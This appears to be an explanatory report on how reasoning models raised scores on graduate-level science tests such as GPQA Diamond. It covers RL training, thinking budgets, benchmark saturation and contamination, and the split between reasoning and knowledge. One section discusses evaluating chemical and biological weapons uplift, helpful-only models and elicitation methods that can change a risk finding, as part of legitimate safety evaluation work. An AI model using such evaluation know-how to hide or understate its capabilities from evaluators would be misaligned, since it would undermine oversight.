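# Reasoning models and the threshold of expert-level hazardous scientific knowledge

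## What are reasoning models, and what makes scientific knowledge hazardous?

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the other leading developers soon followed. These models do much better than their predecessors on hard questions in mathematics, programming and science. Some of that science also applies to biological and chemical weapons. The training that made the models more useful to chemists and virologists therefore also raised a security problem, because a model that answers like an expert might give someone with little scientific training an ability that used to take years to acquire.

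### From predicting text to solving problems

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the developer feeds the model text and has it predict each next token. After every prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more probable. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The text includes scientific papers, and the model learns most of the facts it can reproduce about chemistry or biology during this stage.

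Prediction alone works poorly on problems that take many steps. *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI from the week after o1-preview came out, explains why with an addition example. A model completes "2+2=" at once because that string is common in its training text. A sum of seven numbers probably never appeared there, so the model has no familiar completion to use. But if it writes down the running total after each operation, every step becomes a small sum of a kind that is common in its training text. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought.

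At first, users had to prompt language models to reason step by step. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this by placing a few worked examples in the prompt before the question. Asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more, the model answered 27 with ordinary prompting, but after seeing a worked example it wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. On a standard set of school word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest models, while small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than with ordinary prompting. In two control experiments, the model either printed a row of dots in place of the reasoning or gave the reasoning after the answer, and scores stayed near the level of ordinary prompting. The gain therefore seems to come from writing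 out the steps before answering, since neither the extra computation nor a reminder of relevant facts accounts for it.

Prompting is limited, though, because it doesn't change the model's parameters. The model imitates worked solutions from its training text, and published solutions seldom include a wrong turn followed by a recovery, so errors accumulate. Understanding AI calculates that a model with a 2% chance of a mistake at each step would reach the right answer to a 50-step problem only about 36% of the time.

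In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem and receives a score, and training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers had already used this method with human ratings as the score, mainly to make chatbots more pleasant to use. For reasoning, they turned to verifiable rewards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these do not require human feedback. A program can score an attempt by comparing a number with the known answer, running code against test cases, or checking a multiple-choice answer against the key.

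The Chinese developer DeepSeek published an unusually full account of the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model, R1-Zero, started from a pretrained model and saw no human demonstrations of reasoning in between. For each question the model produced 16 attempts. A program rewarded an attempt for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the right markers, and it placed no constraint on the reasoning itself. Each attempt then received an "advantage", which compares its reward r with the rewards of the other attempts at the same question:

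A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and that a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0, ignoring the format reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers that of the tokens in the wrong ones, while another term keeps the model from drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself. The model learns only from questions it solves some of the time, because the rewards are all equal when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

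DeepSeek ran this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or roughly 5.3 million attempts. Accuracy on a 2024 American high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also wrote longer answers without being told to, and began to check earlier steps and switch to other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when rechecking its work. It also had flaws, such as mixing English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, and DeepSeek added further training stages to make the released model's output readable.

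OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 similarly learned to correct mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and try something else when an approach failed, but it gives far less detail about the method. A seating puzzle in the Understanding AI article shows the difference this makes. Fifteen wedding guests, several of whom refuse to sit together, have to fit at five tables. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, filled three tables, was left with guests who could not share the remaining two, and seated them there anyway. The new model tried and revised arrangements for 35 seconds and found one that worked.

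Prompting can improve an older model's answers, but it is probably not a substitute for training a model to reason. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the instruction "think step by step" on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, asking each question 25 times per condition. Compared with asking for an immediate answer, the instruction raised older models' average scores by between 4.4% and 13.5%, though some of them also became less consistent. The changes for the three reasoning models were +2.9%, +3.1% and −3.3%. The instruction adds little to a model already trained to work step by step. *To CoT or not to CoT?*, an analysis of more than 100 papers, found that chain-of-thought prompting had large benefits mainly in mathematics and logic.

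### The thinking budget

Longer chains of thought take more computation, so their length has to be limited. The thinking budget is the amount of computation, usually counted in tokens, that a model may use on one question or task. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a page of documentation for programmers, gives a minimum of 1,024 tokens, recommends starting at 16,000 or more for complex tasks, and notes that returns diminish as the budget grows. Anthropic's newer models adjust the amount of thinking to each request, and the programmer can set only a general level of effort, not a fixed number of tokens.

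The thinking budget can change a test result considerably. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) gives an open model's scores on a set of questions that combine text and images. With thinking switched off, the model got 68.9% right. With a budget of 1,024 tokens it got only 61.6%, probably because it ran out of tokens before its reasoning had made much progress. The score rose to 72.3% at 4,000 tokens and 75.2% at 8,000, then levelled off at 76.0% at 16,000. The model was the same in every run, so a score describes a model together with a budget, and an evaluator who allows too little thinking will underestimate what the model can do.

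### What makes knowledge hazardous

Security specialists group weapons that can cause mass harm under the abbreviation CBRN: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Evaluations of AI models concentrate on chemical and biological weapons. In the system card for o1, the document on safety testing that accompanied the model's full release, OpenAI (2024) explained this focus by saying that these weapons have the lowest barriers to entry among catastrophic risks.

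Most of the relevant science is dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate research and weapons work. Vaccine designers need to understand how a virus enters a cell, for example, and a rule that kept models from discussing it would mostly hurt medicine. The danger of a fact therefore depends less on its subject than on who lacks it, how hard it is to get elsewhere, and what other obstacles remain once a person has it. According to Bengio and colleagues, some experts argue that equipment, regulated materials and the difficulty of the procedures would still hold a novice back, whatever a model can explain.

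Part of that difficulty is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. Evaluators try to test for it with special questions. For one set, OpenAI and the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific looked for answers that are obscure to anyone outside the field, or that only people who have tried a procedure themselves would know. But once an expert has put bench experience into a multiple-choice question, that knowledge has become at least partly explicit. A correct answer shows that the model can supply the information, but not whether the information would help someone carry out the procedure.

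The security risk depends on uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with a model than with other resources such as the internet. If 30 people in 100 succeed with the internet alone and 45 in 100 succeed when they also have a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. The comparison group is essential, because a model that repeats what any search engine would have found in the same time provides no uplift. Running this experiment on actual weapons, or publishing the results, could violate national law or international treaties, so according to Bengio and colleagues, researchers often measure help with harmless stand-ins, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. They then have to judge how well success at the stand-in carries over to the real task.

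Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, but a refusal during testing doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. So they also test a "helpful-only" model, a version without refusal training. OpenAI's equivalent in the o1 tests was a "pre-mitigation" model. The company left the public versions out of one comparison with human experts because those versions consistently refused parts of it.

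Elicitation covers the prompts, tools and thinking budget that evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability, and changing it can reverse a finding. The independent evaluator METR tested o1 on a series of computer tasks. With simple supporting software, o1 did worse than an existing public model. With slightly adapted software, which among other things let it choose between six options at each step, o1 did better than the best public model. OpenAI called its own results a lower bound on the potential risk because another evaluator or a determined user may find a better method.

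### Knowing, answering and enabling

Discussions of hazardous knowledge often treat three different claims as one: that a model knows a fact, that it answers questions experts find hard, and that it enables a person to do something they otherwise could not. An ordinary laboratory problem shows how these claims differ. Suppose a student thaws a vial of human cells, a routine first step in much medical research, and finds most of them dead a few days later.

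If a student asks why their cultured cells are dying, a model has the relevant facts if it can state what any textbook contains, such as that these cells grow at about 37 °C and that bacterial contamination usually turns the liquid around them cloudy. Answering a hard question also requires inference. When the student reports that the liquid is clear, the incubator is working normally and the trouble began just after the cells moved to a new flask, the model has to infer that the cells probably spent too long in the enzyme that detaches them from the surface. People tend to recognise this pattern only after ruining a few flasks themselves. Even a correct diagnosis enables something only if the student's next batch survives and would have died without the model's help.

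That last claim needs a different kind of test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) included cell culture in a trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Success depended on laboratory results rather than written answers. A participant had to carry a common human cell line through three successive transfers, with at least 70% of the cells alive after the first and at least 85% after each of the others. An automated counter measured cell survival, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used a model.

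A model's good answers may not be enough to help a novice grow living cells. Whoever writes an exam question has already picked out the observations that matter and put them in technical language, whereas a novice looking at a flask may not notice that anything is wrong. Hong and colleagues add that novices may be unable to recognise a mistaken answer or think of the right follow-up question. Novices also have to practise sterile technique and judging cell health by eye. Conversely, a model could in principle provide real uplift while still failing the questions that stump specialists, because a beginner's main obstacle may be something that every expert finds easy. Bengio and colleagues note that models let novices find relevant information, and fit it to their situation, faster than internet searches do.

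In its December 2024 assessment of o1, OpenAI distinguished between answering expert-level questions and enabling people to do the work. The model scored above the median expert on multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI nonetheless concluded that o1 could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat but did not enable non-experts to create one, because the work takes hands-on skills that a model cannot replace. Models have become far stronger since then. Whether OpenAI's reasoning still holds depends on how much of a practical skill can be taught through words and pictures, and some models can now give advice over live video and audio. Exam questions are also much cheaper than laboratory trials, so there are many measurements of what models can answer and few of what people can do with their help. It remains unclear whether a model that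 answers questions experts find hard also enables people to do what they otherwise could not.

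## How far did reasoning models raise scores on graduate-level science questions?

The usual measure of scientific ability in language models is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of multiple-choice questions that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 then got 39% right on the hardest subset, GPQA Diamond. In September 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning models scored between 73% and 78%, higher than the PhDs it had recruited for comparison. The best models of 2026 score about 96%. Most of that rise probably reflects real ability, but GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, too few to measure small differences, and a few of its official answers are in doubt.

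### Questions that resist a search engine

Rein and colleagues wanted questions that specialists could answer but other clever people could not, even with web access. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote each question with four possible answers and an explanation of the correct one. Another expert in the same field tried the question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and a further expert tried the new version. Skilled people from outside the field then attempted it with unrestricted web access. Guessing would have given them 25%. They spent more than 30 minutes on each question on average and got 34% right, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026).

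*GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the independent evaluation company Vals AI, includes an example question about two quantum states that last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The solver must choose which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell the states apart. A web search on the topic soon turns up the uncertainty principle, but the solver still has to see that a short lifetime makes a state's energy uncertain, calculate that the uncertainty here is a little under 10⁻⁶ electronvolts, and choose the only larger option, 10⁻⁴. This takes a physicist a minute or two, but someone from another field may find the right formula and not recognise that it applies.

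The main set has 448 questions. The Diamond subset keeps the 198 that both expert validators answered correctly and no more than one in three non-experts got right. This filter removes many ambiguous questions, because agreement between two specialists who independently reach the question writer's answer is good evidence that the answer is sound.

### Which experts?

Writers cite at least four different scores for human experts, and whether a model counts as above "PhD level" can depend on which one they pick.

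Experts who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field scored 65% on the full GPQA set, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised in retrospect. The 74% is a better estimate of what experts know, but the 65% is a fairer comparison with a model's score, because models' mistakes are not discounted in this way. Both figures include questions that the Diamond filter later removed because the experts had failed them, so neither is a good baseline for Diamond, though they are often used as one. For example, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, another evaluator's results page, attributes the 65% and the non-experts' 34% to the 198 Diamond questions.

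The original validators scored about 81% on the Diamond questions. This overstates their ability, because their own correct answers were the main reason a question was included in Diamond. The score is probably below 100% because the selection also let in some questions that an expert first got wrong and then conceded were sound. The figure is still useful as a high bar, because a model that scores above 81% has beaten the experts even on questions chosen in their favour.

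The best human baseline for Diamond comes from OpenAI, which recruited PhDs who had no part in selecting the questions. They scored just under 70%. *GPQA*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, gives the figure as 69.7% but credits it to the original GPQA paper. OpenAI's announcement does not say how many experts took part or how long they had, so the baseline is less certain than a figure of 69.7% suggests. The comparison also understates the models' breadth, because the human figures come from specialists answering in their own subjects, while a model answers in all three.

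### From 39% to 96%

OpenAI's o1 announcement reported scores on a test of graduate-level science questions of 50.6% for GPT-4o, 73.3% for o1-preview and 77.3% for the full o1 model, which was released in December. The usually quoted 78% for o1 comes from a majority vote, in which the model answers each question 64 times and its most common answer counts. Voting raised GPT-4o's score by 5.5 points but o1's by only 0.7, so most of o1's remaining errors were consistent and more attempts would not have fixed them. OpenAI called o1 the first model to surpass human experts on the test, but added that this did not make it more capable than a PhD in all respects. The overall score also combines very different results in physics, chemistry and biology.

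Vals AI and Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, have each run many models on Diamond using their own fixed methods. The table shows their results beside the developers' own, where available.

| Model | Released | Developer's figure | Epoch AI | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50.6% | 49% | 50.3% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 77.3% | 76–77% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | – | 84% | 80.8% |
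| o3 | April 2025 | – | 82% | 84.1% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 87.5% | 87% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85.7% | 85% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | – | – | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | – | – | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | – | – | 95.2% |

Models thus outscored OpenAI's PhDs in late 2024 and passed the flattering 81% figure in the spring of 2025. The highest score on Artificial Analysis's page is 96.3%, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Vals AI has archived the test and no longer runs it on new models because it considers performance saturated, meaning the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

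Developers do not seem to have exaggerated their models' scores. Epoch AI ran eight leading models itself, and its results differed from the published scores by at most 3 points. None of the differences was statistically significant.

The same model can score very differently depending on how it is tested. UK AISI's page lists GPT-5.1 at 65.2%, while Vals AI measured 86.6%. The most likely reason is that the model had little or no thinking budget in the lower run. Formatting also matters. Epoch AI gives no credit for answers in the wrong format, so some small models have scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Formatting errors may also explain why Epoch AI measured only 50% for o1-preview, while OpenAI reported 73.3%. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, 31%, is also well below the 39% reported at the test's launch, so the starting point of the rise is uncertain by several points.

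### A break in the trend, or a faster stretch of it?

Scores were already climbing before o1. In Epoch AI's runs, the best score by a model without reasoning training rose from 31% for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 57% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024, a gain of 26 points in 15 months. o1 then added about 20 points in three months, a much faster rise than any earlier one in the record.

Whether progress sped up after o1 depends on how it is measured. Scores rose by about 18 points in the 14 months between o1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using Epoch AI's figure for o1 and Vals AI's for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In points, this was somewhat slower than progress before o1. But scores cannot exceed 100%, so the share of wrong answers may be a better measure. That share fell from 69% to 43% in the 15 months before o1, a cut of less than two-fifths, and from 23% to under 5% in the 14 months after it, a cut of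 four-fifths. GPQA scores alone establish that there was a jump in late 2024, but not whether the rate of progress changed afterwards.

Broader measures suggest that AI progress sped up with reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. For three of the four, two straight lines worked best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three that sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers, which makes reinforcement learning easy to apply. Multiple-choice science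 questions are just as easy to check, but open-ended scientific work is harder to check, so the speed-up may not carry over to it.

One of those three measures is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. However, another Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration in the same index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out. Such methods can date an acceleration only roughly, and developers were already spending more on reinforcement learning by then, so reasoning models may be the most visible part of a change that began a little earlier.

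METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) measured ability by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. In mid-2025, these horizons were 50 to 200 minutes or more for science questions, competition mathematics and programming, and were doubling every two to six months. METR warned that its result for any single test was noisy, but science does not appear to have lagged behind mathematics or programming.

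The jump can also be expressed as an increase in training computation. Before reasoning models, Epoch AI found that a tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gain of about 12 points on Diamond, at least among models large enough to do better than chance. At that rate, the 27 points between GPT-4o and o1 would have required nearly 200 times as much computation. Epoch AI later fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of related models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and estimated that early reasoning training was worth roughly a tenfold increase in pretraining, which is still a large gain from one change in method. The two estimates differ because they assume different curves, and the second is better suited to comparing a model with its direct successor.

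Models without reasoning training were still improving. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 without such training, scored 69% in Epoch AI's runs, about level with the recruited PhDs. Without reasoning models, expert-level scores might therefore have come only some months later. However, by early 2025 developers may have been training their ordinary models on text written by reasoning models, which would make GPT-4.5 and its contemporaries a less reliable guide to progress without reasoning models. The evidence fits a sharp rise in scores with o1, followed by progress that was clearly faster in mathematics and programming and possibly faster in science.

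### What 198 questions can settle

Any test is a sample of the questions that its authors could have asked. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error from this sampling, is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 78% on 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.78 × 0.22 / 198) ≈ 0.029, or about 3 percentage points, so the model's true rate on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 84%. Averaging repeated runs on the same questions removes some of the randomness in the model's answers, but the model might still score higher or lower on a different set of 198 questions.

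The PhDs' 69.7% has a similar standard error. If the two errors were independent, the 8-point gap between o1 and the experts would be about 1.9 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The comparison is probably somewhat more precise than that, because the model and the experts answered the same questions. Still, o1's lead was narrow, and the claim that models outscore PhDs on Diamond became secure only in 2025. GPT-5's lead of about 16 points is nearly four standard errors.

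A score of 96% on GPQA Diamond has a standard error of only 1.4 points, but it leaves about eight wrong answers, and each question is worth half a point. The ten best models on Vals AI's list score between 93.2% and 95.5%, a spread of fewer than five questions, so their order means very little. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 2.3 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro on Diamond but almost 8 points above it on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a larger gap than the one between o1 and GPT-5.

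Some of the last few errors may not be errors. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 20 experts, most with a PhD in a relevant field, review the Diamond questions and their worked solutions. The researchers marked seven of the 198 questions as unreliable because the new experts disagreed with the question's author. In several of these cases, one of the original validators had also expressed doubt.

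Statistics on many models' answers can also help reveal wrong official answers. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the answers of 114 models to look for suspect questions in seven tests, including Diamond. On a hard but sound question, stronger models choose the official answer more often than weaker ones do. If the official answer is wrong, stronger models tend to choose it less often. Several strong models judged the official answer wrong for 95% of the 200 items across all seven tests that best fitted this second pattern, leaving aside items with no single best answer. Land and Bikel did not check Diamond's answers this way, because judging them takes specialists, and assumed for this comparison that they were all correct. Their result therefore doesn't show how many Diamond answers are wrong.

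If the official answers to all seven questions that Recchia and colleagues marked were wrong, a perfect solver would score 191 out of 198, or 96.5%, which is almost exactly GPT-6 Astra's 96.3%. The match may be a coincidence, since experts can disagree about a correct answer and the best models may be getting other questions wrong. But the test probably leaves little or no room for real improvement, and a score of 99% would raise the suspicion that a model had memorised the answers.

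Models may have memorised the questions, which have been public since 2023. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a direct test for this on four public base models, which have had little training beyond pretraining. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Sometimes a model wrote out other questions from the same test that were not in the prompt, with every option and the correct answer. Baidu's model reproduced 34.6% of GPQA's main set this way, while models from DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi reproduced none of it.

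The check counts only complete matches, so a model could pass it and still have been trained on the questions in another form. It also does not cover the leading commercial models, whose base versions are not public. The agreement between developers' scores and Epoch AI's does not rule out contamination, because both used the same public questions and memorised answers would raise both scores equally. The better argument against contamination as the main cause is that models from at least half a dozen developers have passed 90%, and that reasoning models improved on many other tests over the same period. Leaks may well account for a few points in some models, but they are a poor explanation for a rise of more than 50 points.

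### Harder tests

GPQA used a benchmark design that had worked for years, with text-only questions, answers that are easy to grade, and problems that human experts can solve within a few hours. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called this design obsolete and GPQA "clearly saturated". It recommended that new tests drop at least one of these features, for example by using images, setting much longer tasks, or posing problems that no human has solved.

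The science tests evaluators now use follow this advice to varying degrees. Humanity's Last Exam is the closest to GPQA in form, with 2,500 questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, plus a private set for detecting models that have overfitted to the public one. Its larger size makes it more precise, since a score near 50% has a standard error of 1 point, against 3.6 points for Diamond. In SciCode, models write programs for 288 parts of 80 laboratory problems from 16 scientific disciplines. CritPt has 71 research-level physics challenges. The revised version has 70 and lets models run code. Terminal-Bench-Science, still at version 0.1, has 70 research workflows written by specialists in fields from the life sciences to engineering. Models must complete each one on a computer, and separate automatic checks test whether they succeeded.

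These tests are harder than GPQA, but they may not stay useful for as long. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged that models had not yet saturated every test aimed at top human experts, but that they had improved rapidly on them. It saw more room for improvement in visual and spatial reasoning. In an informal trial, its staff laid out the parts of a piece of flat-pack furniture and asked models which step of the instruction manual first used each part. The best models got about 40% right, while people seemed able to finish the task in well under half an hour.

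## Does the gain come from better reasoning or from more knowledge?

Most of the gain comes from better reasoning. Scores rose most on questions that require calculation, and the same model does better when it thinks before answering, even though the facts stored in its parameters stay the same. But the two explanations overlap, because reasoning also helps a model recall facts it learned in pretraining and could not otherwise produce. Reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned and cannot work out, and biology seems to depend on such facts more than physics does.

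### Physics, chemistry and biology

OpenAI's o1 announcement gave GPQA Diamond scores by subject. The number of questions in each subject can be worked out from the majority-vote percentages in the same announcement.

| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | Fall in wrong answers, GPT-4o to o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% | 82% |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% | 41% |
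| Biology | 19 | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% | 20% |

o1 outscored GPT-4o by 33 points in physics, 25 in chemistry and only 8 in biology. We would expect this if o1 had better reasoning than GPT-4o but little more knowledge. A physics question often needs a few well-known equations and a long calculation, whereas a chemistry or biology question is more likely to depend on how a particular compound or protein behaves. Results on other tests fit the same explanation. On a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, GPT-4o scored 9.3% and o1 scored 74.4%, but on MMLU, a broad exam that mostly covers textbook knowledge, the scores were 88.0% and 90.8%.

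The biology figure is very imprecise, though, because it comes from only 19 questions. Each question is worth more than 5 points, and o1's score has a standard error of about 11 points. o1's gain over GPT-4o amounts to one or two questions, and in the majority vote o1-preview beat o1 in biology, by 14 correct answers to 13. The chemistry result is more reliable, but o1 still got more than a third of those questions wrong.

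Another weakness of the comparison is that OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether GPT-4o and o1 are based on the same pretrained model. If o1 had a newer one, some of its gain could come from extra knowledge. Separating the two explanations requires a comparison that keeps the pretrained model fixed.

### The same model with and without reasoning

DeepSeek built its ordinary chatbot, V3, and its reasoning models on the same pretrained model, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores for all of them. SimpleQA and its Chinese counterpart consist of short factual questions that need almost no reasoning.

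| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics competition | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 68.0% | 66.4% | 63.7% |

The mathematics score doubled and the GPQA score rose by 12 to 17 points, while factual recall rose slightly in English and fell in Chinese. Part of the fall in Chinese came in the last stage of R1's training, which also taught it to be harmless, so it may reflect refusals rather than lost facts. R1-Zero is the more informative of the two reasoning models because it had no worked solutions to copy. It was trained with rewards based on whether its attempts were right, and a model would learn chemistry very slowly that way.

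The small amount of training material also suggests that the gain comes from better reasoning, since a few thousand problems can change how a model works but cannot contain much scientific knowledge. The Chinese company Alibaba used only 3,995 problems in the main reinforcement learning stage for its Qwen3 models, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). After 170 training steps, the largest model's score on the same mathematics competition had risen from 70.1% to 85.1%.

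Some models can answer with or without a chain of thought, which allows an even closer comparison. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested three open models with and without reasoning, forcing them to leave the reasoning section empty in the second case. Reasoning raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B from 45.2% to 60.1% on trivia questions and from 25.9% to 80.9% on competition mathematics. But Olmo-3-7B gained about 14 points on each, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed on either.

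Such comparisons probably understate the value of reasoning, because a model with thinking switched off may still reason in its answer. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), three Qwen3 models answered mathematics and GPQA questions in "no-think" mode, and another model judged that 92–100% of the answers contained implicit reasoning. This may be why the smallest of Ma and Hewitt's models lost so little performance when its reasoning section was empty.

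Among scientific questions, extra thinking helps most with those that involve mathematics. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined ten existing science tests into a suite of 15,567 questions. Moving GPT-5 from low to high effort raised its score on the whole suite by only 3 points. It could either answer most of the questions at low effort or not answer them at either setting. The gain was 12 points on a subset of 1,260 questions that two smaller OpenAI models had failed at low effort and solved at high effort. Human reviewers attributed 90% of a sample of those low-effort failures to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge.

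Even a very large thinking budget leaves a gap between subjects. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) describes a test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the equivalent of 256 attempts at each GPQA question, with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking, and a separate scoring model chose among the answers. Claude scored 84.8% overall and 96.5% in physics. If the test had the same mix of subjects as OpenAI's, Claude got about 76% of the chemistry and biology questions right. Some of the official answers may be wrong, but many of the questions Claude missed probably needed something that more thinking could not provide.

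### Eight tests of biology

Because GPQA Diamond has so few biology questions, larger biology tests are a better guide. *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (Lennart Justen, 2025) tested 27 models that the major developers released between November 2022 and April 2025. Each model took eight tests, ten times each, covering molecular biology, genetics, cloning, virology and biosecurity.

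The tests ranged from college-level biology and questions about research abstracts to planning DNA cloning experiments and answering questions about laboratory problems in the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test. Several models matched or exceeded experts on GPQA's biology questions, on the cloning problems and on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Biology scores therefore rose substantially over the period, even though o1's gain on 19 questions was small. But the 27 models differ in size and pretraining as well as in reasoning, and the trend alone cannot show which of these mattered.

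Justen's comparisons within single models are more useful here. Telling a model to reason step by step did not substantially improve its score over just asking the question. But OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are trained to reason, usually scored higher when set to reason more. On GPQA, Meincke and colleagues found much the same difference between prompted and trained reasoning. The instruction probably changes little because modern chatbots already write out some steps unprompted. A higher effort setting adds no facts to a model, so the gain from trained reasoning must have come from better use of information it already held.

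Scores on three of the eight tests stopped rising well below 100%. Justen thought this was more likely due to errors in the tests, as with the last few questions of GPQA Diamond, than to a limit on what models know about biology.

### Supplying the missing facts

If a model fails because it lacks knowledge, giving it the relevant facts should help. Li and colleagues tested this with two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question through the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, extracted the general facts from its chain of thought, and put those facts into the small model's prompt. A typical fact was a definition or mechanism, stated without reference to the question. The researchers checked the facts from 300 chains of thought by hand and found none that gave away an answer.

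Copies of both models were also trained to imitate R1's reasoning on about 462,000 mathematics problems, which contained no science. Each model therefore has four conditions. LAB-Bench is a set of questions about practical biology research.

| Condition | Qwen, GPQA | Qwen, LAB-Bench | Llama, GPQA | Llama, LAB-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.3% | 32.4% | 28.1% | 33.6% |
| With reasoning training | 39.5% | 30.2% | 36.2% | 34.8% |
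| With R1's facts | 47.2% | 41.4% | 43.6% | 42.3% |
| With both | 53.5% | 41.2% | 53.8% | 45.6% |

On GPQA, the facts helped more than reasoning training, and the two together helped most. On LAB-Bench, the facts added about 9 points to each model, while reasoning training alone made almost no difference. So for these small models, missing facts were the main obstacle in practical biology. Larger models already store far more facts, so adding them should help less relative to reasoning training.

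However, supplying R1's facts also gives a model the benefit of R1's work in picking out which of the thousands of facts in chemistry or biology mattered to the question. A model that knew them all might still have failed to do this. Li and colleagues therefore took the facts that appeared in the reasoning of the mathematics-trained copies and quizzed both the original models and the copies on them. The scores were about the same (for Qwen on the facts from GPQA questions, 72.3% for the original and 73.0% for the trained copy). Yet when they put those facts into the original Qwen's prompt, its score on another science-heavy exam rose from 59.0% to 63.7%. Practice in mathematical reasoning had evidently made the model better at recalling relevant facts it already knew.

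### Recalling what the model already holds

This effect appears even on questions that need no reasoning. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the name of the club where the band Oasis played its first gig. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the article text leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, including two that reversed the fact, for instance by naming the club and asking for the band.

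The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. For models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, compared with 5–20% of those not stored. The benefit was greatest for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts rose by 20 percentage points for the least-visited Wikipedia pages and by 11 for the most popular.

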